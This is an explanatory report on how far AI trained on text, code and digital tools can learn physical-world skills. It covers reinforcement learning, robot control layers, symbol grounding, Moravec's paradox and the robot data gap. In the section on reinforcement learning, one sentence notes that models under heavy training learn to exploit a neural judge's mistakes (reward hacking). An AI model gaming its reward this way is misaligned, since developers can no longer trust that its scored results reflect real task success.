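# Learning without a body: how far AI trained on text, code and digital tools can reach into the physical world

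## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text and computer code, and increasingly from practice with software tools. They write programs, solve mathematical problems and operate computers. A robot also needs skills such as locating an object, gripping it without crushing it and keeping its balance. Researchers disagree about how much of this a system can learn without ever controlling a robot, and about how much any shortfall matters for AI as a whole. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists the usual grounds for doubt: language models respond too slowly for a moving world, judge space poorly and have a weak understanding of physical cause and effect. Isola thinks these objections are weaker for newer models.

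The debate often runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether a system can learn without a body, from digital environments alone. A digital environment is software in which the system acts and sees the results, such as a terminal, a website, a game or a simulator. If practice there makes the system better at new tasks, it has learned something without a body.

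That learning may not carry over to physical tasks, so a model that is excellent at using a terminal may be very poor at controlling a robot's gripper. The physical-world gap is the difference between a system's performance on digital tasks and its performance on comparable physical ones. Measuring it requires trials on robots or in simulations accurate enough to stand in for them.

Whether the remaining gap limits AI progress depends on which work requires the missing skill. If the work that improves AI is digital, such as writing training code, progress could be almost untouched even by a wide gap, but a narrow one could still slow it if chip factories or laboratories depend on that skill. A robot dropping a cup is therefore evidence about transfer to physical tasks, but it is weak evidence about learning in general and close to no evidence about the speed of AI research.

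### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they minimise the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, and long documents such as scientific papers.

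Pre-training rewards imitation. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, rewards results. The model attempts a task, a verifier (a program or judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded) scores it, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this well, since an answer either matches the known solution or does not, and a program either passes its tests or fails. DeepSeek's earlier report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the arithmetic. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and answer i, with reward rᵢ, received an "advantage":

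Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Useful practice questions are therefore ones the model answers correctly only some of the time.

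This method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without human examples of worked reasoning at this stage. That is good evidence that a system can improve a great deal without a body, at least where a computer can check the answer. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A single robot making one attempt a minute would need ten years to make as many.

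The method also depends on reliable checking. DeepSeek's researchers did not use neural networks to judge these reasoning tasks, because they had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. For V4, they let a model use written criteria to grade tasks that no simple rule can check. A person can see at a glance whether a cup stands safely on a shelf, but a computer needs a camera and some kind of judge to tell.

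A coding agent adds tools to the trained model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message. The loop lets an agent write a program, run it, read the error and fix it. Developers also use such loops for training, and one DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once. The tool doesn't have to be software, so a tool call can also move a robot arm.

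### How a robot puts a cup on a shelf

Robot control usually works in layers, with slow decisions at the top and fast corrections at the bottom. For an arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, perception turns camera images, and sometimes depth and touch readings, into facts about the scene, such as where the cup is, which way its handle points and where the shelf has room. Planning puts the steps in order, from grasping the cup to letting go of it. The next layer turns each step into movement commands, such as a path for the gripper. This often requires solving a geometry problem called inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles q such that f(q) = x, where x is the wanted position of the gripper and f gives the gripper's position for any set of joint angles. Joint control then drives the motors, comparing the measured angles with the targets and correcting the difference.

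Control rates differ from robot to robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes in cabinets, which is close to the cup task. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster one turns camera, touch and joint readings into joint targets 200 times a second (200 Hz), and a third handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI models, lists the original Helix's slow network at 7 to 9 Hz. Older designs ran more slowly. The largest version of RT-2, a Google model from 2023, issued one to three movement commands a second, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

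In this report, a problem is digital if its inputs, its answer and the check on the answer all fit inside a computer. By this definition, the cup task divides as follows.

| Layer | Work on the cup | Example rate | Digital problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find the cup, its handle and a free spot | With each new camera image | Largely, once the image exists |
| Planning | Order the steps | 7–9 Hz in the first Helix; seconds per decision for a large language model | Yes |
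| Movement commands | Set a path for the gripper or targets for the joints | 1–3 Hz in RT-2, 200 Hz in Helix 02 | The geometry is; the grip on the cup is not |
| Joint control | Drive the motors and react to contact | 1,000 Hz in Helix 02 | No: the code is digital, but the arm's motion is the test |

Real systems don't separate these parts as neatly as the table does. In Helix 02, the two upper networks handle perception, which has no separate module. But the table shows where text and code could help most. A program can compute a good path to the cup, and the robot can still fail to grasp it because the cup is wet.

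*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares computer use with robot use, expresses the same division in a formula. A task-level action aₖ, such as "place the cup", becomes a control signal u(t) that runs from time tₖ until the next step begins, and the conversion depends on the robot's body. At 1,000 Hz, a three-second reach contains 3,000 control updates. Clicking a button involves no comparable period of physical control, so the survey compares the two settings by task steps rather than control updates.

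A language model can enter this stack at different levels. In code-as-policy, it writes a program, and the program alone runs the robot. In live control, the model chooses commands as the robot acts, so its own speed matters. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that Anthropic published, estimates that direct control of a legged robot's joints needs about 83 commands a second. Language models answering without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Slowness rules out some physical tasks and only makes others take longer. A robot that is falling over can't wait for the next command, but an arm bolted to a table can pause between movements while the cup on the table stays where it is.

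### Text-only, multimodal and robot-trained systems

Claims about "what AI can do with robots" often don't specify the kind of AI, although systems called AI are trained on very different data. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, including code. It cannot view an image, but a tool can give it the coordinates of a cup as numbers. A multimodal model also takes in images, and sometimes video or sound. Either may be a general-purpose model, which is built for many tasks and not specialised for robots. A robot-trained model has learned from records of robots in motion. It is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. To make RT-2, the first VLA according to Williams, Google's researchers took a language model that could already process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

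The label "text-only" describes a version of a model and may not fit its successor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could not view images in the robot experiments in *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes results on visual tasks. A model with "no robot training" may still have had some exposure to robotics. Berman and colleagues point out that standard control exercises, such as balancing a pendulum, appear often in the text that models learn from, which is partly why they added a new pinball-like task.

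*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, shows how easily a result about one kind of system can mislead people about another. The company fine-tuned its robot-trained model on household jobs such as turning a key and washing a greasy pan, mostly with less than nine hours of data per task. The resulting policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. When the company fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that lacked the earlier robot training, that model never succeeded. It got 9% of the way through a task on average, compared with 72% for the robot-trained model.

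This is strong evidence that robot data matters when a network must produce the movements itself. It doesn't show what a language model can do by writing a program that calls ready-made tools for vision and motion. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that their text-only model performed about as well as a comparable multimodal one. But the tool that picked objects out of the camera image had learned from images, so the complete system was not text-only. Similarly, a multimodal model that supervises a VLA relies on the VLA's robot training. And a VLA stacking cups on its own isn't evidence that it learned to grip from text.

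### Moravec's paradox

People expected physical skills to come late long before language models existed. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Moravec (1988) observed that computers reach adult level comparatively easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, for them to match "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. Moravec's explanation was that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of evolutionary experience, so people see and grasp without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec doubted that it was hard in itself and thought it seemed so because people have not yet mastered it.

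*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes this argument more precise. The human genome, at about 3 billion base pairs, is far too small to store the settings of some 100 trillion synapses. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person still has to learn to grasp objects. Erdil argues that a skill is harder to automate if it is old and if being better at it long helped animals survive and reproduce, and easier if AI can train on far more data than a person ever encounters. Erdil therefore expects mathematics, AI research and software to be automated early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery later. A year later, Physical Intelligence noted that models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still could not write down the answer with a pencil.

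The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox as a forecasting tool. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks will show an inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, even if there is none across all tasks. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a "hard" skill until deep learning broke through around 2012.

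The sampling objection is a good argument against treating the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against narrower comparisons within a single task, such as choosing a chess move and physically moving the piece, where the difference in difficulty was real and lasted for decades. The vision example is a more serious challenge because it shows that, once the data and computing power are available, AI can quickly acquire a skill that is ancient and effortless for people.

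At most, then, the paradox supports a rough order in which tasks will be automated. It gives no dates or length for the delay. It also does not imply that a system without a body cannot learn to put a cup on a shelf, or that AI progress will slow. Erdil's list puts AI research among the early tasks, and if that is right, AI could go on improving for years while plumbers kept their jobs.

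## What text alone can teach about the physical world

A text-only model may process millions of sentences about cups without receiving an image of one. Long before anyone connected a language model to a robot, philosophers and linguists asked what such a system could learn about cups beyond how people write about them.

How well text can teach someone about the physical world depends on the kind of knowledge. A writer can state a fact in one sentence, for example that ceramic breaks or that a wet cup is slippery. Another kind of knowledge is the structure of a perceptual space, meaning how its parts relate to one another. For example, orange lies between red and yellow, and left is the opposite of right. Nobody needs to state the structure of colour, because thousands of passing remarks about sunsets and paint reflect it. Motor skill, such as closing a gripper on a wet cup just firmly enough,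 is much harder to put into words.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which became the standard form of the sceptical case. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that a person who reads no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could look up one character, find another, and match inputs to outputs so well that an observer sees no mistakes. The person would still not know Chinese, because each definition leads only to more characters. Harnad concluded that some symbols need a direct connection to things in the world, which people have through their senses.

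This position is milder than it may seem. Harnad's target was symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he hoped to solve the problem by combining it with neural networks. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his theory, the senses need to ground only a basic set of symbols, and language can build the rest by combining them. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls grounding through the senses direct and grounding through language indirect. On this view, a text-only model may lack only the basic set, and experiments can show how large that set has to be.

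### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used the argument against language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only send the sort of praise B used to send. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give any useful help.

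In the argument behind the story, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding e means working out i from it, and i usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. They argue that because a language model's training data contain only expressions, the data can't determine which intentions belong to which expressions, and adding more text doesn't help.

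The definition is reasonable, but part of the conclusion follows from the definition alone. Bender and Koller consider systems that learn translation from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who wants to know what a text-trained system can do will care about the accuracy of the translation, whether or not the process behind it counts as understanding.

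The premise about training data fits fewer systems now than in 2020. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn only by predicting strings of text. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program's inputs and outputs, could not learn to execute programs. They concede that real code collections include unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these would have partial grounding. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a verifier runs their programs and scores the results. The premise therefore no longer holds for code, though it still holds for physical objects such as coconuts if the model takes in only text.

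The weakest step in Bender and Koller's argument is the claim that no amount of text could be enough. They reason that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a short program can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and a network that captures the regularities behind the messages can likewise answer ones it has never seen. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give workable advice for such requests, so the prediction has failed for written answers.

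Bender and Koller also said that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model still cannot do this, if only because it receives no images. For robotics, the important question is how much the model would still have to learn if it were given a camera.

### Chalmers's reply

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) questions a more general assumption, that genuine thought requires senses. As he summarizes the case against language models, they lack genuine thought because they lack senses. To test the assumption, he imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might begin with arithmetic, judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this seems incoherent. Chalmers concludes that such a being is possible unless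 someone can show that thought depends on sensing in some hidden way.

He then considers several theories that might supply one, including the views that concepts consist partly of sensory experience and that thinking involves the body or physical action. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker. Chalmers finds good support for the weak versions. It is plausible that the concept "red" draws on seeing red, for example, but much less plausible that the concept "two" depends on any sense.

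A language model differs from a pure thinker because it receives and produces text. Chalmers argues that this would let a thinking system learn from testimony and refer to particular things. A causal chain connects Barack Obama to a system that reads many sentences about him, much as one connects him to a person who knows him only from newspapers. But without senses, the system would only partly grasp "red", would have only a mathematical conception of space, and would not fully understand how to ride a bicycle.

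Philosophers dispute whether being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. Even if pure thinkers are possible, it doesn't follow that training on the internet produces one, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. But his reply shifts the burden of proof to those who hold that models cannot think because they have no senses. They have to defend that claim for all thought, including arithmetic. Chalmers's concessions are just as useful here, because they leave room for text to teach facts and structure but little practical skill.

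### Colour and direction

Early experiments looked for perceptual structure in language models. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could connect words for directions and colours to a simple world. They wrote out small grids as text, showed each model a few examples of what "left" meant in them, and tested it on related words such as "right". Small models mostly failed, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could apply several words for which it had seen no examples. Chalmers summarises this and related work as showing that the colour and direction spaces of text-trained models are nearly isomorphic to those of multimodal models. This means that relative distances are roughly the same in both, so colours that are close together in one are close together in the other.

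Even with an isomorphism, a system could have every distance between colours right and be unable to identify which point in the space is the red of a ripe tomato. A few labelled examples can settle that for the whole space, just as two or three known landmarks are enough to orient a map. This is close to Harnad's idea of a small grounded set that supports the rest of a vocabulary. The evidence is stronger for directions than for colours, since web pages often contain numerical colour codes next to colour names. In both cases the "world" consisted of symbols, which are much tidier than a camera image.

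### What ratings of words reveal

In a larger study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of human concepts text can convey. They had four models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 dimensions and compared the results with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or how concrete something is, did not refer directly to the senses or to movement. Six concerned senses such as smell and touch, and five concerned movement, for example how much people experience "flower" through actions of the torso.

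The researchers used agreement between individual people as the benchmark. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
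| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The decline from the first row to the last fits the idea that text conveys motor experience poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom describe movements in detail, and because concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

They also credit training on images with part of GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Other results weaken the case for images. Gemini had also trained on images but matched people on no sensory dimension, and in a supplementary test, DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain much of GPT-4's lead.

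The main tests used models from 2023, and newer ones do better when asked directly. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 more recent models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers ran this test to explain an earlier result, in which they asked the same models to name whatever properties came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". When they sorted the answers into categories, no model scored above 0.37, against a ceiling of more than 0.9, because the models offered too many word associations and too few feelings. The models seem able to report what people experience when asked, but seem not to draw on it in the same way unprompted.

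None of this measures physical ability. When Xu and colleagues first asked about bodily experience, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked what "human beings" experience. A model could give perfect ratings without being able to move an arm, or do badly on the torso question and still write a good program for grasping a flower.

### How training on text helps with images

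If text conveys structure, a model trained on it should need relatively little help to make sense of pictures. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 100 controlled experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, then attached a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process. They trained the combined system on a million captioned images and a few million instructions, about 2 million of which involved images, then tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Because the later stages stayed the same, they could trace differences in the scores to the text.

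A small amount of text describing how things look was essential, but the benefit soon levelled off. Adding text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture. In a finer search, the best blend had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. The gains were modest. Average scores in that search ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%, and when Han and colleagues trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each, the one with more reasoning text scored 38.6% and the other 37.3%.

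Text helped most with questions that require reasoning about an image, and this held across three vision encoders. Performance on perception, such as reading small print or spotting an object, depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images. The title is therefore a little overstated, because these systems could not see until they had an encoder and had been trained with images. Text had supplied part of the ability to reason about the encoder's output. For the cup on the shelf, this could help a model work out that the free space is too narrow, but only once another component has found the cup and the space.

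### Estimating sizes and speeds

A robot also needs numbers. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, tested whether multimodal models can extract them from video. Each of the 3,355 questions comes with a short clip and one true quantity, such as the size of an object, and asks for another, such as its speed. The calculation needs a scale factor γ that converts pixels into real units:

γ = known size in metres / size in pixels, and real speed = γ × speed in pixels per second

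In one example on Li and colleagues' project website, the task is to find the speed of a billiard ball in a video, given its diameter of 57.4 mm. Suppose the ball is 20 pixels wide. The scale γ is then 2.87 mm per pixel, so if the ball crosses 200 pixels in a second, it is moving at about 57 cm per second. Answers earn partial credit for each of ten tolerance levels they meet. The strictest is 5%, so an answer that is 8% off meets the other nine and earns 90%.

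ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1%, the best result among 21 models, and people judging by eye scored 55.6%. Both scores are far below what exact measurement of the pixels would allow. To find out how the models got their answers, Li and colleagues removed the videos from 161 of the questions. ChatGPT-5.1 fell from 56.1% to 39.0%, keeping about 70% of its score. An earlier model, ChatGPT-5, did better without the videos. The researchers then kept the videos but multiplied the given quantity by factors between 0.001 and 700. The correct answer changes by the same factor, yet ChatGPT-5.1's score dropped to 15.4%.

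Ehsan Adeli, the senior researcher on the project, told Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) that the models' plausible answers are "little more than guesswork". That is a fair description of their ability to measure, but the guesses also show how much a system can absorb about ordinary sizes and speeds before it sees a particular scene. All these models had also trained on images, so the guesses don't show how much of this knowledge came from text. Altering the quantities makes the test less natural, since a car several kilometres long is absurd, and a model that ignores such a figure may have good general knowledge but fail to follow the question.

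Scores have risen since then. *SceneRuler* (2026) reports 62.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on a public portion of QuantiPhy. That is above the human score, though the model and the humans answered different sets of questions. The paper's own system scored 70.9%. It uses GPT-6.1 to list the objects and plan how to measure them, other software to track the objects and estimate depth, and a numerical solver to fit the quantities. In 2025, Li and colleagues had asked models to go through similar steps on their own, and only three of the 21 improved. Dividing the task into steps seems to help when dedicated tools do the measuring.

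Models still perform poorly on harder tests. In *PhySimCode* (2026), models receive a video of a physics experiment and write a program that reproduces it. GPT-6 Astra's programs ran without errors every time, but only 5.19% of its estimates of the physical parameters came within 20% of the right value. The model could evidently express the physics in code but could rarely estimate the parameters accurately from the video.

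### LeCun's comparison of bytes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text is simply too small a source. In a comparison that he has repeated in talks and posts since 2024, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. If each carries 10 bytes a second, the total is:

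5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated that a large language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens of text, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data. The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions. He later used one byte per fibre per second, which cuts the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which is almost the same amount of data at three bytes per token.

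Even a large and certain difference in bytes would not show a difference in useful information. Let D be the data and Y something worth predicting, such as whether a grip will hold. In information theory, I(D; Y) ≤ H(D), meaning that what D reveals about Y cannot exceed the total information in D. A byte count puts an upper limit on H(D), so it only limits how much D could reveal about Y. Four years of television static would fill as many bytes as four years of watching people handle cups, but would teach nothing about grip. Ordinary vision is also highly repetitive, since most moments look almost exactly like the one before. LeCun replies that this repetition makes learning possible, because a system can discover structure by predicting one part of a scene from another. He is right, but his argument is about the kind of data, not the number of bytes.

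Text records what people thought worth telling after observing the world, so a few words about wet ceramic can sum up what was learned from many broken cups. Writers also leave out what every reader knows from experience, including most of what a hand does when it picks up a cup. The number of bytes in a text doesn't measure how much experience it condenses or how much it leaves out.

The comparison also conflates the amount of data with the efficiency of the learner. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text was equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading. A child learns to speak from a few years of conversation, but starts with a brain that evolution has shaped and chooses what to look at and touch. Eyesight is clearly not essential to children's general intelligence. Xu and colleagues point to studies in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts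 much as sighted people do. But those people had other senses and a body, so these studies provide little evidence about a system that has neither.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

LeCun also has a broader argument, which doesn't depend on the byte count. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". LeCun wants AI to learn world models instead, which predict how a scene will change, usually given an action. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher at Stanford and a co-author of QuantiPhy, has called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and also sees models of space and physics as the next step. Deepak Pathak, a co-founder of the robotics company Skild AI, goes further, arguing that general intelligence has to be built on experience of acting in the physical world.

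If "general" intelligence includes catching a ball, Pathak's claim is close to true by definition, because the system needs something to catch with. The claim is much bolder if it means that a system without a body cannot reason well about anything. DeepSeek-R1's large gains in competition mathematics from practice on text alone count against that version. So does Chalmers's observation that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training did about equally well on most written exams. In Han's experiments, reasoning learned from text even helped with questions about pictures.

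These results don't refute a more cautious version of the claim, that text-trained systems may reason well about abstract matters but still go wrong where a task depends on details people rarely write down. The poor motor ratings and the failures to measure from video both fit this view, which gives world-model advocates a good reason to collect video and robot data. But a language model may not need to acquire all of this knowledge itself, since a camera, a tracking program or a robot-trained network can supply some of it while the model is working.

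## What makes physical tasks different from digital ones

A camera and a tracking program can give a language model the position of a cup, but not its weight or how hard the gripper is squeezing it. The physical-world gap has several causes, and they need different remedies. Better reasoning, for example, may reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn a task, but it won't stop a motor from wearing out. The table gives a rough judgement for each part of the gap.

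| Part of the gap | Better reasoning | More data | Better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Helps a little, by labelling recordings | Helps directly | Helps if it makes recording cheaper |
| Hidden quantities, such as mass | Helps to choose a revealing test | Gives typical values | Helps, through force sensors |
| Slow, costly trials | Can reduce the number needed | Can reduce the number needed | Helps, through more and cheaper robots |
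| Missing resets and verifiers | Helps with many tasks | Helps to train judges | Helps, through fixtures and sensors |
| Wear | Hardly helps | Hardly helps | Helps directly |
| Touch | Hardly helps | Helps if the data reflect touch | Helps directly |

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the shortage of robot data in years. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need recordings that pair video with motion commands, and the largest such dataset held about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

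For text, the reading time depends on the number of tokens, the tokens per word and the reading speed:

hours = tokens / (tokens per word × words per minute × 60)

Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. At those rates, DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 billion hours to read. Goldberg gave his own total of 1.2 billion hours in a podcast interview, A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025). For robots, he used the 10,000 hours of data that Physical Intelligence had collected. He rounded the 8,760 hours in a year up to 10,000, which gave him 120,000 years of reading against one year of robot data. Sawtell-Rickson's estimate is only 20,000 years, mainly because it starts from much less text.

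The ratio is more informative than the number of years. The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg as saying that eight hours of work gives just eight more hours of data. That is true of one robot, but 100,000 robots recording 12 hours a day would produce 1.2 billion hours in less than three years. The obstacle is the cost of the robots and their operators. In the A3 interview, Goldberg called the comparison "somewhat naive" and said that closing the gap won't take 100,000 years, though he doubted that general-purpose humanoids would arrive within ten years.

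He would rather start with robots that do one job well enough to sell, and collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. Training on 1% of that data improved the machines' picking accuracy. But Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that data from working robots tends to be very repetitive, and so less useful for learning other tasks.

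Other companies collect data without a robot. For Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and its successor, *GEN-1*, people wore inexpensive recording devices while they worked in homes, warehouses and factories. Xiaomi (2026) gave people handheld grippers with cameras, and Dyna Robotics (2026) used first-person video. NVIDIA adds continuous head and hand tracking to such video, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). Some data still comes from robots. The data company Scale AI reported more than 100,000 hours in 2025, according to Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, and *HumanScale* (2026) compares its results with those of a model trained on 20,000 hours of real-robot data.

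The last column of the next table divides Goldberg's 1.2 billion hours by the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Hours of reading per hour of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's in-house robot data, 2026 | Robots in real homes | 7,200 | 167,000 |
| Physical Intelligence, as Goldberg counts it | Robots under human control | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Robot baseline in *HumanScale*, 2026 | Real robots | 20,000 | 60,000 |
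| Scale AI, 2025 | Robots, some under human control | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| Ambi Robotics, 2025 | Robots sorting packages | About 200,000 | 6,000 |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | People using handheld grippers | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | People wearing devices | 270,000 | 4,400 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | People wearing devices | 500,000 | 2,400 |
| DYNA-2, August 2026 | People, in first-person video | 1,000,000 | 1,200 |
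| NVIDIA, November 2026 | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 are public | 1,200 |

By this count, the gap has shrunk by a factor of 100, but only if we include video of people as robot data. Goldberg excluded it in his editorial because, he argued, software can't recover precise 3D motion from ordinary 2D video. That objection applies to YouTube, which he says holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is weaker for recordings made with hand tracking, which measures the motion directly.

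An hour is also a poor unit for comparing different kinds of data, because people work much faster than someone steering a robot. In an experiment that *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises, an hour of human work yielded 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of robot operation. A policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, against 74 for a policy trained on three hours of robot data. *HumanScale* also reports that first-person human video can be more effective for pre-training than an equal amount of robot data. But human data don't always transfer well, because people and robots move differently, and even perfect hand tracking doesn't remove that difference (*EgoStudy*, 2026).

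Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) identifies diversity as a way to improve a model separate from adding hours. Each extra hour also helps less than the one before. In *HumanScale*, the error in predicting movements followed L = a − b ln(D), where D is the number of hours of human video and a and b are constants. By this formula, going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 would reduce the error only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The trend continued up to 5,000 hours, the most the researchers tried.

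Estimates of how much physical interaction data exists worldwide depend on what is counted. On August 6, 2026, *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, cited an estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality data. But *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) had presented a million hours of human video in May, and on August 10 Dyna announced a model trained on another million.

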